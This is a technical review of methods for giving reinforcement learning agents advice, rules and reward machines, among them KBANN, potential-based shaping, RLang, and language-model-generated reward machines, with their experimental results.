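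KBANN then adds connections with near-zero weights from inputs that the rules left out, and trains the whole network on examples. Training can use these connections to add a missing condition. If the network has an input for "key and door have the same colour", repeated failures with a blue key at a yellow door can increase that input's weight until the unit stays off when the colours differ.

Towell and Shavlik tested this on DNA. One task was to recognise promoters, short sequences that precede genes, among 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The rules, taken from the biological literature, matched none of the promoters. After training, however, the network built from them classified new sequences better than ordinary neural networks and other methods that learned from examples alone. Its advantage over ordinary networks was greatest with few training examples. Rules that cannot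 classify examples on their own can evidently still direct a learner to the right features.

### Advising an agent while it learns

KBANN needs its rules before training starts and labelled examples afterwards. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) adapted it for an agent that learns from reward and can receive advice at any time. The agent was a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of every action in the current state. An observer watched it act and wrote advice in a small programming language. One piece of advice was to move east and then north if an enemy was nearby to the west and an obstacle was nearby to the north.

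A compiler turned the advice into hidden units and added them to the existing network. For "IF has_key AND facing_door THEN toggle", the new unit would have two weights of 4, a threshold of 6 and a connection to the output for toggling. If that connection has weight 0.5, the rule adds 0.44 to the estimated value of toggling when both conditions hold, and 0.06 when one is missing.

Advice with several steps requires memory. The unit for "move east" also switches on a marker, and at the next step the network receives the marker and the previous action as inputs. A second new unit uses them to recommend moving north. Loops work in a similar way.

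Learning then continues as before. After each action, Q-learning compares its estimate Q(s, a) with r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If toggling keeps achieving less than the network predicted, the connection that favours it weakens. Maclin and Shavlik relied on this process to gradually reduce the influence of bad advice.

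They tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with obstacles, enemies and rewards to collect. Every agent trained for 3,000 episodes, and some received one set of advice after the first 1,000. Nandivada (2000) reports the average results per episode in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*.

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
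| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised total reward by 30 to 52 percent. Agents advised on eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many enemies as agents without advice, and agents advised on being surrounded survived longest. This suggests that the agents used the content of the advice and did not simply benefit from having more hidden units.

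The researchers also gave advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and the agents ended up with about the same reward each time. An observer can therefore wait to see what an agent does badly before giving advice. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) found that further advice later in training brought further gains. But Gustafson objected in *Paper Review #5* (2000) that it was unclear from the 1994 experiments how advice reduces the amount of training needed, since the new units themselves need training. The table compares agents after the same number of episodes, so it can't be used to resolve this objection.

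### Rules in the training loss

Advice can also influence a learner without adding units, through the quantity that training minimises. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, write each rule as a preference between two actions. Whenever the rule's condition holds, the Q-value of the preferred action should exceed that of the other by at least β. Their learner minimises

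ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit.

ModelSize keeps the weights small, DataMisfit measures disagreement with the agent's experience, and AdviceMisfit measures how far the Q-values are from satisfying the preferences. Suppose the advice is to prefer toggling to turning left by at least β = 0.1 when facing the door with the key. If the Q-values learned from experience are 0.50 for toggling and 0.48 for turning left, the gap is 0.08 too small. A large μ favors widening it. Because μ decreases during training, an agent can follow advice early on and disregard it later if experience contradicts it.

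Torrey and colleagues needed this flexibility because a program had extracted their rules from a different task. The agent first learned when to pass to keep the ball in a simulated soccer game. In a second game it had to score, so its passes also had to bring the ball closer to the goal. The old rules were incomplete for this game but still sped up learning substantially. The learner used a weighted sum of features instead of a neural network.

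*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) adds logical formulas to the training of a deep Q-network. It uses Logic Tensor Networks, which give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If A is true to degree a and B to degree b, then "A and B" is true to degree ab, and "if A then B" to degree 1 − a + ab. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the conditional is true to degree 0.55. The loss is 1 minus the combined truth of the formulas, so training adjusts the network to make them truer.

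The SymDQN agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid, collecting crosses worth +1, squares worth 0 and circles worth −1. Three formulas helped it recognise shapes from the image by requiring that every shape have a label, that no shape have two, and that no two shapes share one. The formulas do not determine which label belongs to circles, because they are satisfied equally well if any two labels are swapped. The same kind of symmetry gives rise to reasoning shortcuts, but it does no harm here because another network learns from experience what reward follows each label.

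The researchers then tried two ways of using the predicted rewards. One was a fourth formula in the loss, which required an action with a higher immediate reward than another to also have a higher Q-value. The other was a filter, turned off during training, that removed actions whose immediate reward was more than 0.5 below the best available. Scores in the table are fractions of the maximum possible, averaged over five runs.

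| Version | Score after 50 epochs | Score after 250 epochs | Circles collected after 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 0.24 | 0.64 | 10% |
| With shape and reward predictors | 0.43 | 0.66 | 8% |
| Predictors and fourth formula | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0% |
| Predictors and filter | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Predictors, fourth formula and filter | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0% |

The predictors mostly helped early in training, and the filter improved the score throughout. The fourth formula made the agent avoid circles but lowered its final score below that of the ordinary network. Amador and Gierasimczuk suggest a likely reason. If a thin wall of circles separates the agent from many crosses, the best policy is to accept a small loss and go through the wall. The correct Q-value includes the later crosses, so the formula is false in these situations, and training on it distorts the values. The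 filter is equally short-sighted, but it cannot distort what the network learns.

Neither would help much in the key-and-door task, where every action has an immediate reward of 0 until the agent is next to the goal. They would not even identify lava as dangerous. Letting the fourth formula's weight fade during training, as GRAIL can do with its written definitions, might at least keep the formula from permanently limiting the agent's performance.

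### Extra reward that cannot be farmed

A simple way to convey "get the key first" is to give the agent 1 point whenever it picks up the key. But if the agent can also drop the key, it can earn 50 points by picking it up and dropping it 50 times, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. The best policy under this reward is to keep picking up and dropping the key and never open the door.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, potential-based reward shaping. The person gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

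F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 0 without the key and 1 with it, and γ = 1. Picking up the key earns 1 − 0 = 1 and dropping it earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two. With γ = 0.9, picking up the key earns 0.9 and dropping it one step later earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the two still cancel.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards, each discounted by γᵗ, add up to

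Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every final state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which does not depend on what the agent did. The same argument applies from any later state s, so shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It subtracts the same number from every action and leaves the best action unchanged.

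The final potentials must be 0, because otherwise the agent could pick up the key, walk into lava and keep the point. When they are 0, the agent loses 1 − 0 = 1 point on stepping into the lava. The reward of 0.02 for every forward step that taught an agent to walk in circles is not based on a potential. If it were, then with γ = 1 the rewards would add up to 0 whenever the agent returned to the same state.

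This guarantee holds for any Φ, even if the person chooses it badly. The agent may not find the best policy any sooner, though, and a misleading potential may slow it down considerably.

### RLang and the value "unknown"

Most languages for advising agents cover only one or two parts of a task, such as its rewards or hints about actions. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, designed a language for all the parts of a Markov decision process. Its main statements are:

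- `Factor`, `Feature` and `Proposition`, which name parts of the state, quantities computed from it and yes-or-no conditions
- `Goal`, which marks the states the agent should reach
- `Effect`, which predicts the next state or the reward
- `ActionRestriction`, which rules out actions in certain states
- `Policy`, which recommends actions
- `Option`, which defines a longer action by when it can start and when it ends, with steps that the agent may have to learn for itself

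The key-and-door knowledge could be written like this in RLang style, where `S` is the state, `A` is the action, and a prime marks a value at the next step. A door state of 2 means locked, and 0 means open.

```
Factor door_state := S[3]
Proposition has_key := S[4] == 1
Proposition facing_door := S[5] == 1
Proposition lava_ahead := S[6] == 1
Proposition can_unlock := has_key and facing_door and door_state == 2

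Effect main:
    if can_unlock and A == toggle:
        door_state' -> 0

ActionRestriction avoid_lava:
    if lava_ahead:
        Restrict forward

Policy main:
    if can_unlock:
        Execute toggle
```

RLang compiles such a program into partial functions, which return values only for the cases the program covers. If the learner queries the effect of toggling at the locked door with the key, the result is that the door opens. If it queries the effect of turning left, or the recommended action in an empty corridor, the result is `unknown`. Unlike "nothing happens" or "probability 0", `unknown` is not a claim about the world. If the program gives outcomes whose probabilities add up to 0.8, RLang also assigns the remaining 0.2 to `unknown`. People can therefore write down the little they know and let the agent learn the rest.

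Each learning algorithm uses the parts of a program that it can. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues gave a Q-learner a program containing the movement rules and rewards for a 6 × 6 grid with four lava pits. Before its first step, the agent computed starting Q-values from this partial model, using 0 wherever information was missing. It earned high rewards much earlier than an agent without the program, even though the program ignored the one-in-three chance that a move would fail. However, the informed agent took random actions 1 percent of the time and the other agent 10 percent, so part of the informed agent's advantage may come from moving into lava by chance less often.

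In a simulated moon landing, the agent used a written policy as its starting policy. Control passed at random between this policy and a network trained with PPO. The written policy acted with probability β, which decreased during training, so the agent first followed the advice and then improved on it. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a program that accelerated in the direction the car was already moving averaged −119 points, short of the usual standard of −110 for solving the task.

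Options helped with longer tasks. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the program named steps such as collecting wood and going to a workshop, but left the agent to learn how to do several of them. The agent solved the task, while an ordinary deep Q-network did not. These comparisons used five runs each and mostly appear as learning curves, so they show that very different learners can use the language but are weaker evidence of how much time it saves in general.

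An action restriction is the riskiest of these statements because the agent can never try the forbidden action and so cannot discover that the restriction is wrong. In MiniGrid, "do not step forward into lava" is safe, but "do not toggle a door without the key" would also stop the agent from opening doors that are closed but not locked.

RLang statements also depend only on the current step and the next one. A rule about something that happened earlier therefore needs a state variable that records it, or an automaton that tracks progress. Someone still has to write the code, although RLang's designers hope to have programs translate ordinary sentences into it.

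### Learning from a model that is wrong

*Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) examines what an agent can learn from someone who is wrong about important parts of the task. The paper's household robot must pick up a red key, recharge its battery, open a red door and reach the room behind it. The person believes any key will work, does not know about the battery and expects the door to stay open after the robot goes through.

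The person's model is a list of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and facts it makes true or false. According to *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions* (2020), plans computed from such models can help agents learn faster than they would with standard methods. A common approach is to train a separate policy for each action in the plan. The household robot can never complete "go through the door" as described, because completing it would require being in the room with the door still open.

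Guan and colleagues therefore ignored the actions and kept only the landmarks, the facts that every plan in the model has to make true, along with their order. In this case they are having a key, opening the door and reaching the destination. The method requires a classifier for each fact and a model that meets two conditions:

- The facts that define the goal are true only in real goal states.
- At least one real route to the goal makes the facts true in the same order as some plan in the model.

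The person's model meets both conditions despite its three mistakes. It would fail the second condition if the key were behind the door and the robot had to open the door some other way first.

Landmarks do not specify which key to take or that the battery matters, so the agent learns several skills for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different states. When skill z reaches the landmark in state s, its reward is 1 + α log p(z | s), where p(z | s) is the estimated probability that a run ending in s used skill z. If no other skill ends there, p = 1 and the reward is 1. If two skills end there equally often, p = 0.5, and with α = 0.5 each receives about 0.65. The agent may therefore learn one skill that opens the door by the shortest route but leaves the battery empty, and another that recharges first. A separate Q-learner chooses one skill for each landmark and receives a reward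 only when the robot reaches the real goal.

The method had high success rates on two versions of the household task, on a Minecraft task and on a Mario game, with a flawed model and ten runs for each. All four alternatives failed on every task, including potential-based shaping with the number of landmarks reached as the potential, even though such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent with only one skill per landmark took the nearest key, which was the wrong one, or opened the door with no charge left. When the model was correct, the single-skill and plan-following agents also succeeded every time, so the extra skills were needed only because of the model's errors.

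This robustness has limits. The second condition depends on how the real task works, so nobody can confirm it from the model alone. The agent also cannot tell useful differences between final states, such as battery charge, from trivial ones, such as a chair's position. In a large environment, it might need a huge number of skills before one happened to differ in the right way.

### Advice that only guides exploration

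In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) used advice only to guide the agent's exploration. They started from R-MAX, an algorithm that records what each action does in each state and assumes that actions it has not tried often enough lead to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries almost everything, which takes a long time. Advice such as "get the key before going to the door" directs it toward the more promising unfamiliar actions first.

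Wrong advice can waste time, but it does not permanently rule anything out. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method guarantees that the agent still finds an optimal policy when actions have fixed outcomes, and a near-optimal one when outcomes involve chance. In their grid worlds, good advice reduced exploration, and misleading advice did not prevent the agent from learning the task.

These guarantees depend on counting what happened in each state, which is practical in a small grid but not for a neural network that rarely sees exactly the same image twice. They also apply only to the agent's final policy, because the agent must be free to step into the lava during learning to find out whether "avoid the lava" is good advice. An action restriction would prevent it from ever doing so.

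## Tasks written as reward machines

Many instructions depend on what has already happened. In "Open the door, then come back to the start", for example, standing on the starting square counts only after the door has been open. RLang can express this only if someone adds a variable that records the door's history. A reward machine keeps such records more systematically. It is a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, that gives the agent reward as the task progresses.

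Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that someone has to program an agent's reward function, but the agent normally receives only the numbers it outputs. They also give the agent the program's structure, so it can treat fetching a key and opening a door, for example, as separate stages.

### The machine for the key-and-door task

A reward machine uses a set P of propositions, which are yes-or-no concepts such as "has key". It consists of:

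- U, a finite set of states, including a starting state u₀
- F, a set of final states that end the task
- δ_u, a transition function that takes the current state and the set of propositions that are true now, and gives the next state
- δ_r, a reward function that takes the same two inputs and gives a number

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) maps each step in the environment to σ, the set of propositions that hold, and the machine receives σ instead of the agent's raw observations. From state u, the machine moves to δ_u(u, σ) and the agent receives the reward δ_r(u, σ). Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general version, in which each machine state has its own reward function over the environment's states and actions.

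| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | Agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ (has key) | Door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ (has key) | Agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ (door open) | Agent is at the goal | u₃ (final) | 1.0 |
| u₀, u₁ or u₂ | Agent is on lava | Final | 0, −0.2 or −0.5 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The first four rows come from *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o wrote them for DoorKey. The lava row is an addition for the key-and-door task. As in potential-based shaping, it subtracts the reward the agent has earned so far, just as dropping the key subtracts the reward for picking it up.

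A machine with a finite number of states cannot keep a count that has no upper limit. It can track "open three doors" with one state per door, but not "put back as many keys as you took" if the number of keys is unlimited.

### Why the agent needs the machine's state

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava square. The agent must visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava (which is harmless in this game) at least once each, in any order. At each step it receives a picture that shows where it is but not where it has been. When it is next to the door, it should step onto the door square if it has not been there yet, and otherwise go elsewhere. The picture is the same in both cases, so a policy π(a | s) that depends only on the picture must give the same action probabilities in both.

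The reward machine for this task has eight states, one for each combination of places already visited. If the agent also receives the current machine state u, its policy becomes π(a | s, u), and it can act differently before and after visiting the door. The pair (s, u) changes according to

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The next pair and the reward now depend only on the current pair and the action, as a Markov decision process requires. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore work without modification. A Q-learner, for instance, estimates Q(s, u, a) instead of Q(s, a).

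A learner that knows the machine's rules can also learn more from each step. After one real step, it can compute the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from every other machine state, and learn from all of these examples. The eight-state machine has one final state, so each step gives seven examples instead of one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these examples counterfactual experiences.

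In DoorKey, the full state already includes whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open, so the reward machine adds no memory and helps mainly by rewarding intermediate steps. For an agent that sees only part of the grid, the machine's state also indicates that the door is open, even when it is out of view.

### From a sentence to an automaton

Writing a reward machine by hand requires someone who knows both the task and the formalism. ARM-FM instead uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. One model, the generator, writes a machine from a description of the task. Its instructions are to reward progress, use as few states as possible and base every transition on a condition in the environment rather than on an action. A second model, the critic, checks the machine for missing cases, setbacks without a penalty and rewards that an agent could exploit.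 The generator then revises the machine, and the two models repeat the process for several rounds.

Another generator and critic write the labelling function as Python code. For "has key", the code checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key". For "door is open", it searches the entire grid for an open door. Both checks use the simulator's internal state, which a robot with a camera would not have.

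The generator also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model converts the instruction into a vector z_u, called its embedding, which the policy π(a | s, z_u) receives along with the observation. Instructions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so an agent that has learned to fetch a blue key may be able to reuse some of that skill to fetch a red one. Plain state numbers would not capture these similarities, because the numbering in one machine is unrelated to the numbering in another.

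The DoorKey machine needed three rounds and no human help, but other tasks did need help. In UnlockPickup, the generator left out the possibility that the agent could drop the key, and a person pointed this out. In KeyCorridor, the first machine rewarded the agent too little, so a person suggested rewarding it for passing through doors or entering new rooms. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, the robot learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled the rewards.

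Two other groups measured how often language models translate a task into a correct reward machine. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 translate each of four tasks five times. The tasks took place in a grid of coloured shapes. o3 wrote a correct machine every time. GPT-4o did so on three tasks, but on the fourth, which required visiting six objects in a partly fixed order, its five machines each had one wrong transition. The correct machine had ten states and eighteen transitions, so one wrong transition would be easy to overlook.

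*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) compared generated reward machines with expert-written ones on twelve tasks, with ten runs per task. When the model wrote a single machine for the whole task, 87 of 120 were equivalent to the expert's. It failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps could be done in several orders, such as opening both a drawer and a window. When it wrote a small machine for each independent part and a program combined them, all 120 were equivalent. The model was given the propositions in these tests. When it also had to invent the propositions, 114 of 120 machines were equivalent and the other six were malformed.

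### Checking a machine by hand

A reward machine is often short enough for a person to check, and checking it can reveal problems that its designers missed. Creus Castanver and colleagues say their extra rewards leave the best policy for the original task unchanged if no loop in the machine gives a positive total reward and finishing gives more reward than any run that does not finish. They state that all their machines satisfy the condition on loops.

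The Meta-World machine in their appendix does not. It gives a reward of 0.2 for moving near an object and 0.4 for grasping it. Letting go incurs a penalty of 0.4 and returns the machine to its starting state, for a net reward of 0.2 per round. Completing the task without detours earns 2.9, so a robot could earn more by grasping and releasing the object fifteen times if the episode is long enough. The published results don't show whether any robot learned to do this.

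### What ARM-FM's agents learned

Creus Castanver and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs per setting and mostly reported learning curves. In MiniGrid, they trained a deep Q-network with a reward machine and compared it with the same network without one, a version with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly. On DoorKey, the agent with the machine earned more reward than each of the others at every grid size, on fixed maps and on maps that changed each episode. It also earned nearly the maximum reward on three longer puzzles, UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, where the others made no progress.

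The researchers also tried a simpler way to get reward from a pretrained model. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare each picture of the grid with a description of the finished task. Agents trained on this score made no progress on any of the puzzles tested. The researchers suspect that CLIP is poor at abstract grid pictures, so the result is little evidence about how newer models would do.

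Craftium is a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. The agent had to mine a diamond, which required collecting wood, stone and iron first. PPO with the reward machine learned the whole sequence, while PPO alone made almost no progress. In Meta-World, agents trained with the machine succeeded more often on most tasks than agents rewarded only for completion. However, a person had adjusted the machine's rewards, so those results do not measure the effect of automatic generation alone.

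To separate the effects of the rewards and the instructions, the group trained each agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, which generates puzzles with varying rules. Agents given only the instructions learned little as the number of tasks grew. Agents given only the machine's rewards did better but had no information about which step they were on. Agents given both kept a high success rate even on ten tasks.

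In the zero-shot test, an agent that had learned tasks A and B was given a reward machine for a new task C and solved it without further training. Task C combined steps similar to ones the agent had practised in the same world, so the test shows that the agent could follow familiar instructions in a new combination, but it did not require any new skills.

### How detector errors accumulate

ARM-FM's labels come from code that reads the simulator, so they are exact as long as the code is correct. A classifier that works from images makes errors, and even a brief error can leave a reward machine in the wrong state after the classifier's output is correct again.

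Suppose a "has key" detector reports a key in 5 percent of the frames where the agent has none. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of no false alarm in 50 frames is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, so about 92 percent of 50-step episodes without a key contain at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to occur in runs because consecutive frames look alike, so they would affect fewer episodes but last longer in each.

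A single detection is also weak evidence. Suppose the agent has the key in 2 percent of frames, and the detector detects it in 90 percent of those frames and falsely detects it in 5 percent of the others. In 1,000 frames, there will be about 18 correct detections (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.9) and 49 false ones (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.05). The probability that the agent has the key after one detection is therefore 18/67, or about 27 percent.

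The damage from a false detection depends on the machine. The DoorKey machine can return from u₁ to u₀, so a false "has key" is usually undone one frame later. A false "door is open" in u₁ moves the machine to u₂ permanently. If that detector has the same error rate, the two errors will coincide in roughly one in nine 50-step episodes. The agent will then head for the goal while it is still behind a locked door, and the machine will give no reward for going back for the key.

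### Tracking a belief over machine states

Parac and Ardon's method, RM-VLM, uses a vision-language model as the labelling function. The model receives images with questions such as "Is the drawer open?" Because the model makes mistakes, RM-VLM maintains a belief ũ, a probability for each state the machine could be in, instead of assuming a single state. It updates this belief after every observation.

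Let L be the set of propositions that are really true and L̃ the set that the vision-language model reports. For each pair of machine states u and u′, the method computes

C[u, u′, L̃] = Σ_L P(L | u) · 1[δ_u(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L).

The first factor is how likely L is when the machine is in state u. The second is 1 if L would move the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. The third is the probability of the report L̃ if L is true, calculated from each proposition's true-positive and false-positive rates. The new belief is

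ũ_t[u′] ∝ Σ_u ũ_{t−1}[u] · C[u, u′, L̃_{t−1}],

scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The reward is the change in how much the machine is expected to have paid so far. For each state u, α_t[u] is the expected total reward up to time t if the machine is now in u. The agent receives

r_t = Σ_u ũ_t[u] α_t[u] − Σ_u ũ_{t−1}[u] α_{t−1}[u].

An example with the key detector uses only the first transition of the DoorKey machine, which gives a reward of 0.2 for getting the key. It assumes that the agent never drops the key and uses the 2 percent from above as the probability of getting it at any given step.

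| Report | Belief that the agent has the key | Reward for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the first frame | 0.27 | +0.054 |
| Key again in the second frame | 0.88 | +0.122 |
| No key in the second frame instead | 0.04 | −0.046 |

The agent receives about a quarter of the reward after it first detects the key. If it detects the key again, it receives most of the rest, but if the next frame doesn't show the key, it loses nearly all of what it received. These changes add up to the expected total at the end of the episode, so a false detection that later frames contradict has almost no effect on the sum.

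The factor P(L | u) can also rule out impossible reports. In Parac and Ardon's grid, every object has a colour and a shape. If the model reports "red" without a shape, the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises only to about 6 percent, compared with 84 percent if it reports "red" and "circle" together.

### RM-VLM's results and the cost of wrong labels

Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM in three domains. GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with coloured circles and triangles. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent collects coloured boxes and balls in a three-dimensional room, which it sees from its own viewpoint. The agents learned from fixed collections of recorded episodes, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, labelled the images.

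The table gives success rates averaged over five runs. "No machine" shows the best result on each task from three alternatives: imitating the recordings, rewarding the agent according to the vision-language model's estimate of overall progress, and rewarding it when the model judges the task complete. Under "Labels trusted", the machine changes state directly according to the model's labels. For the repeated task, the figures are completed cycles as a fraction of the number achieved with perfect labels.

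| Task | No machine | Labels trusted | Belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeated | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: three colours, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
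| Robot: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: put cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld: three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: three balls, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MiniWorld: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

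The reward machine made the largest difference. A separate test suggests that much of this benefit comes from its memory of earlier steps. The researchers gave the vision-language model shuffled frames from perfect runs and compared its progress estimates with the true order of the frames. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the correlation was 0.54. It rose to 0.99 when they split each run at the triangle and had the model judge the two parts separately. Splitting "reach a red object or a triangle" into two questions hardly changed the result, so the model could handle alternatives but had difficulty inferring what had already happened.

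The belief mattered only where labels were poor. In GeoGrid, the labels were right 99.6 percent of the time, and trusting them worked just as well as using the belief. In the robot scenes, overall accuracy was 86 percent, and "window fully open" was right only 59 percent of the time. The window was fully open in 36 percent of frames, so always guessing "no" would have been right 64 percent of the time. Yet agents using the belief opened both the drawer and the window 98 percent of the time. Part of this gain may come from the machines themselves, because in the robot scenes only the belief version had extra states for facts such as "unlocked". Those states prevent a false "drawer open" from counting while the drawer is probably still locked.

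Wrong labels still hurt performance on only one task, closing and locking both the drawer and the window. It was also the only task that required recognising when they were closed. But a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same labels, so the choice of algorithm also contributed to the low score.

To measure the effect of errors more directly, Parac and Ardon flipped correct labels at random in GeoGrid and repeated the task with all six objects.

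| Labels flipped | Episodes in which trusted labels corrupt the machine's state | Success, labels trusted | Success, belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

An agent using a simpler belief, which did not account for what is likely in each machine state, had a success rate of 0 at both 2 and 5 percent. The full method also depends on reasonable estimates of the error rates. With 5 percent of labels flipped, assuming a rate of 2.5 percent did no harm, but assuming 10 percent made the belief so uncertain that the agent learned nothing.

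These results do not yet show that an agent can learn from a sentence and a camera alone. Experts wrote the propositions, machines and probabilities used in the policy experiments, and the error rates came from episodes with known labels. The recordings for GeoGrid and MiniWorld came from a program that usually moved toward whatever would advance the true machine, so they contained much purposeful behaviour. In a further GeoGrid test, however, agents that learned by acting for themselves did as well with the vision-language model's labels as with correct ones.

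### Learning the labels from examples or rewards

Ground-Compose-Reinforce, a framework by Li and colleagues, learns its labelling function from examples. In GeoGrid, they used 5,000 100-step episodes of random movement, with every step labelled. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot task, they steered the robot by hand for 350 episodes. A hand-written program supplied the labels, though people could do this instead.

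The labels make it possible to specify new tasks without new examples. Besides the classifiers, the agent learns to estimate how close it is to making each proposition true or false, which takes ten estimates for five propositions. To judge its progress toward "red or triangle", it takes the larger of the estimates for "red" and "triangle", and for "red and triangle" it takes the smaller. Taking the smaller can overestimate progress. If the agent is near a red circle and a blue triangle, both estimates are high even though the red triangle may be far away.

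Over five runs, the agents succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of episodes on the three GeoGrid tasks with a definite end. In DrawerWorld, they learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no training episode involved deliberately handling more than one box. Without the progress estimates, they scored 0 on every DrawerWorld task, because a robot arm moving at random almost never lifts a box.

Umili and colleagues' neural reward machines need no labels. A person supplies the automaton, and a neural network predicts which symbol applies to each observation. The automaton converts these predictions into a probability for each of its states and then into a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted reward and the reward the agent received. In the experiments, agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents with perfect labels and much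 better than agents with a general-purpose memory network.

The rewards have to carry enough information to tell the places apart. If the agent is rewarded only after visiting the pickaxe, the door and the lava, the reward shows that the last place it visited was one of the three, but not which one. Umili and colleagues therefore used rewards that increased with each step of progress. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains the network in a similar way on tasks in linear temporal logic, a language for statements that use terms such as "eventually" and "always", and reports that this training reduces the problem with sparse rewards.

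Even informative rewards can leave the meanings of symbols undetermined. If the agent can visit the three places in any order, swapping the meanings of "door" and "lava" leaves the predicted rewards unchanged. This is a reasoning shortcut, and it becomes dangerous if someone adds "avoid the lava" to the task. Umili and colleagues wrote a program that finds all such ambiguities in a task. Five symbols can be assigned meanings in 3,125 ways. On average, about 27 of these fit tasks that only involved visiting places, and about 6 fit tasks that also named places to avoid. The key-and-door machine is less ambiguous because the agent has to reach the key, the door and the goal in a fixed order.

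Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the automaton from rewards as well. Their agents generally got more reward than agents with a memory network, but the researchers still had to specify the correct number of symbols. The learned symbols also have no names, so someone would have to work out, for example, that symbol 3 means "door" before using it in an instruction.

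| Method | Source of the automaton | Source of the labels | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | Language model, sometimes corrected by a person | Code written by a language model | Access to the simulator's internal state |
| Li and colleagues | Person or language model | Classifier trained on examples | Hundreds or thousands of labelled episodes |
| Parac and Ardon | Language model, or an expert in the policy tests | Vision-language model | Some labelled episodes to measure its error rates |
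| Umili and colleagues | Person | Network trained on rewards | Rewards that reflect partial progress |
| Dewidar and Umili | Learned from rewards | Network trained on rewards | The number of symbols |

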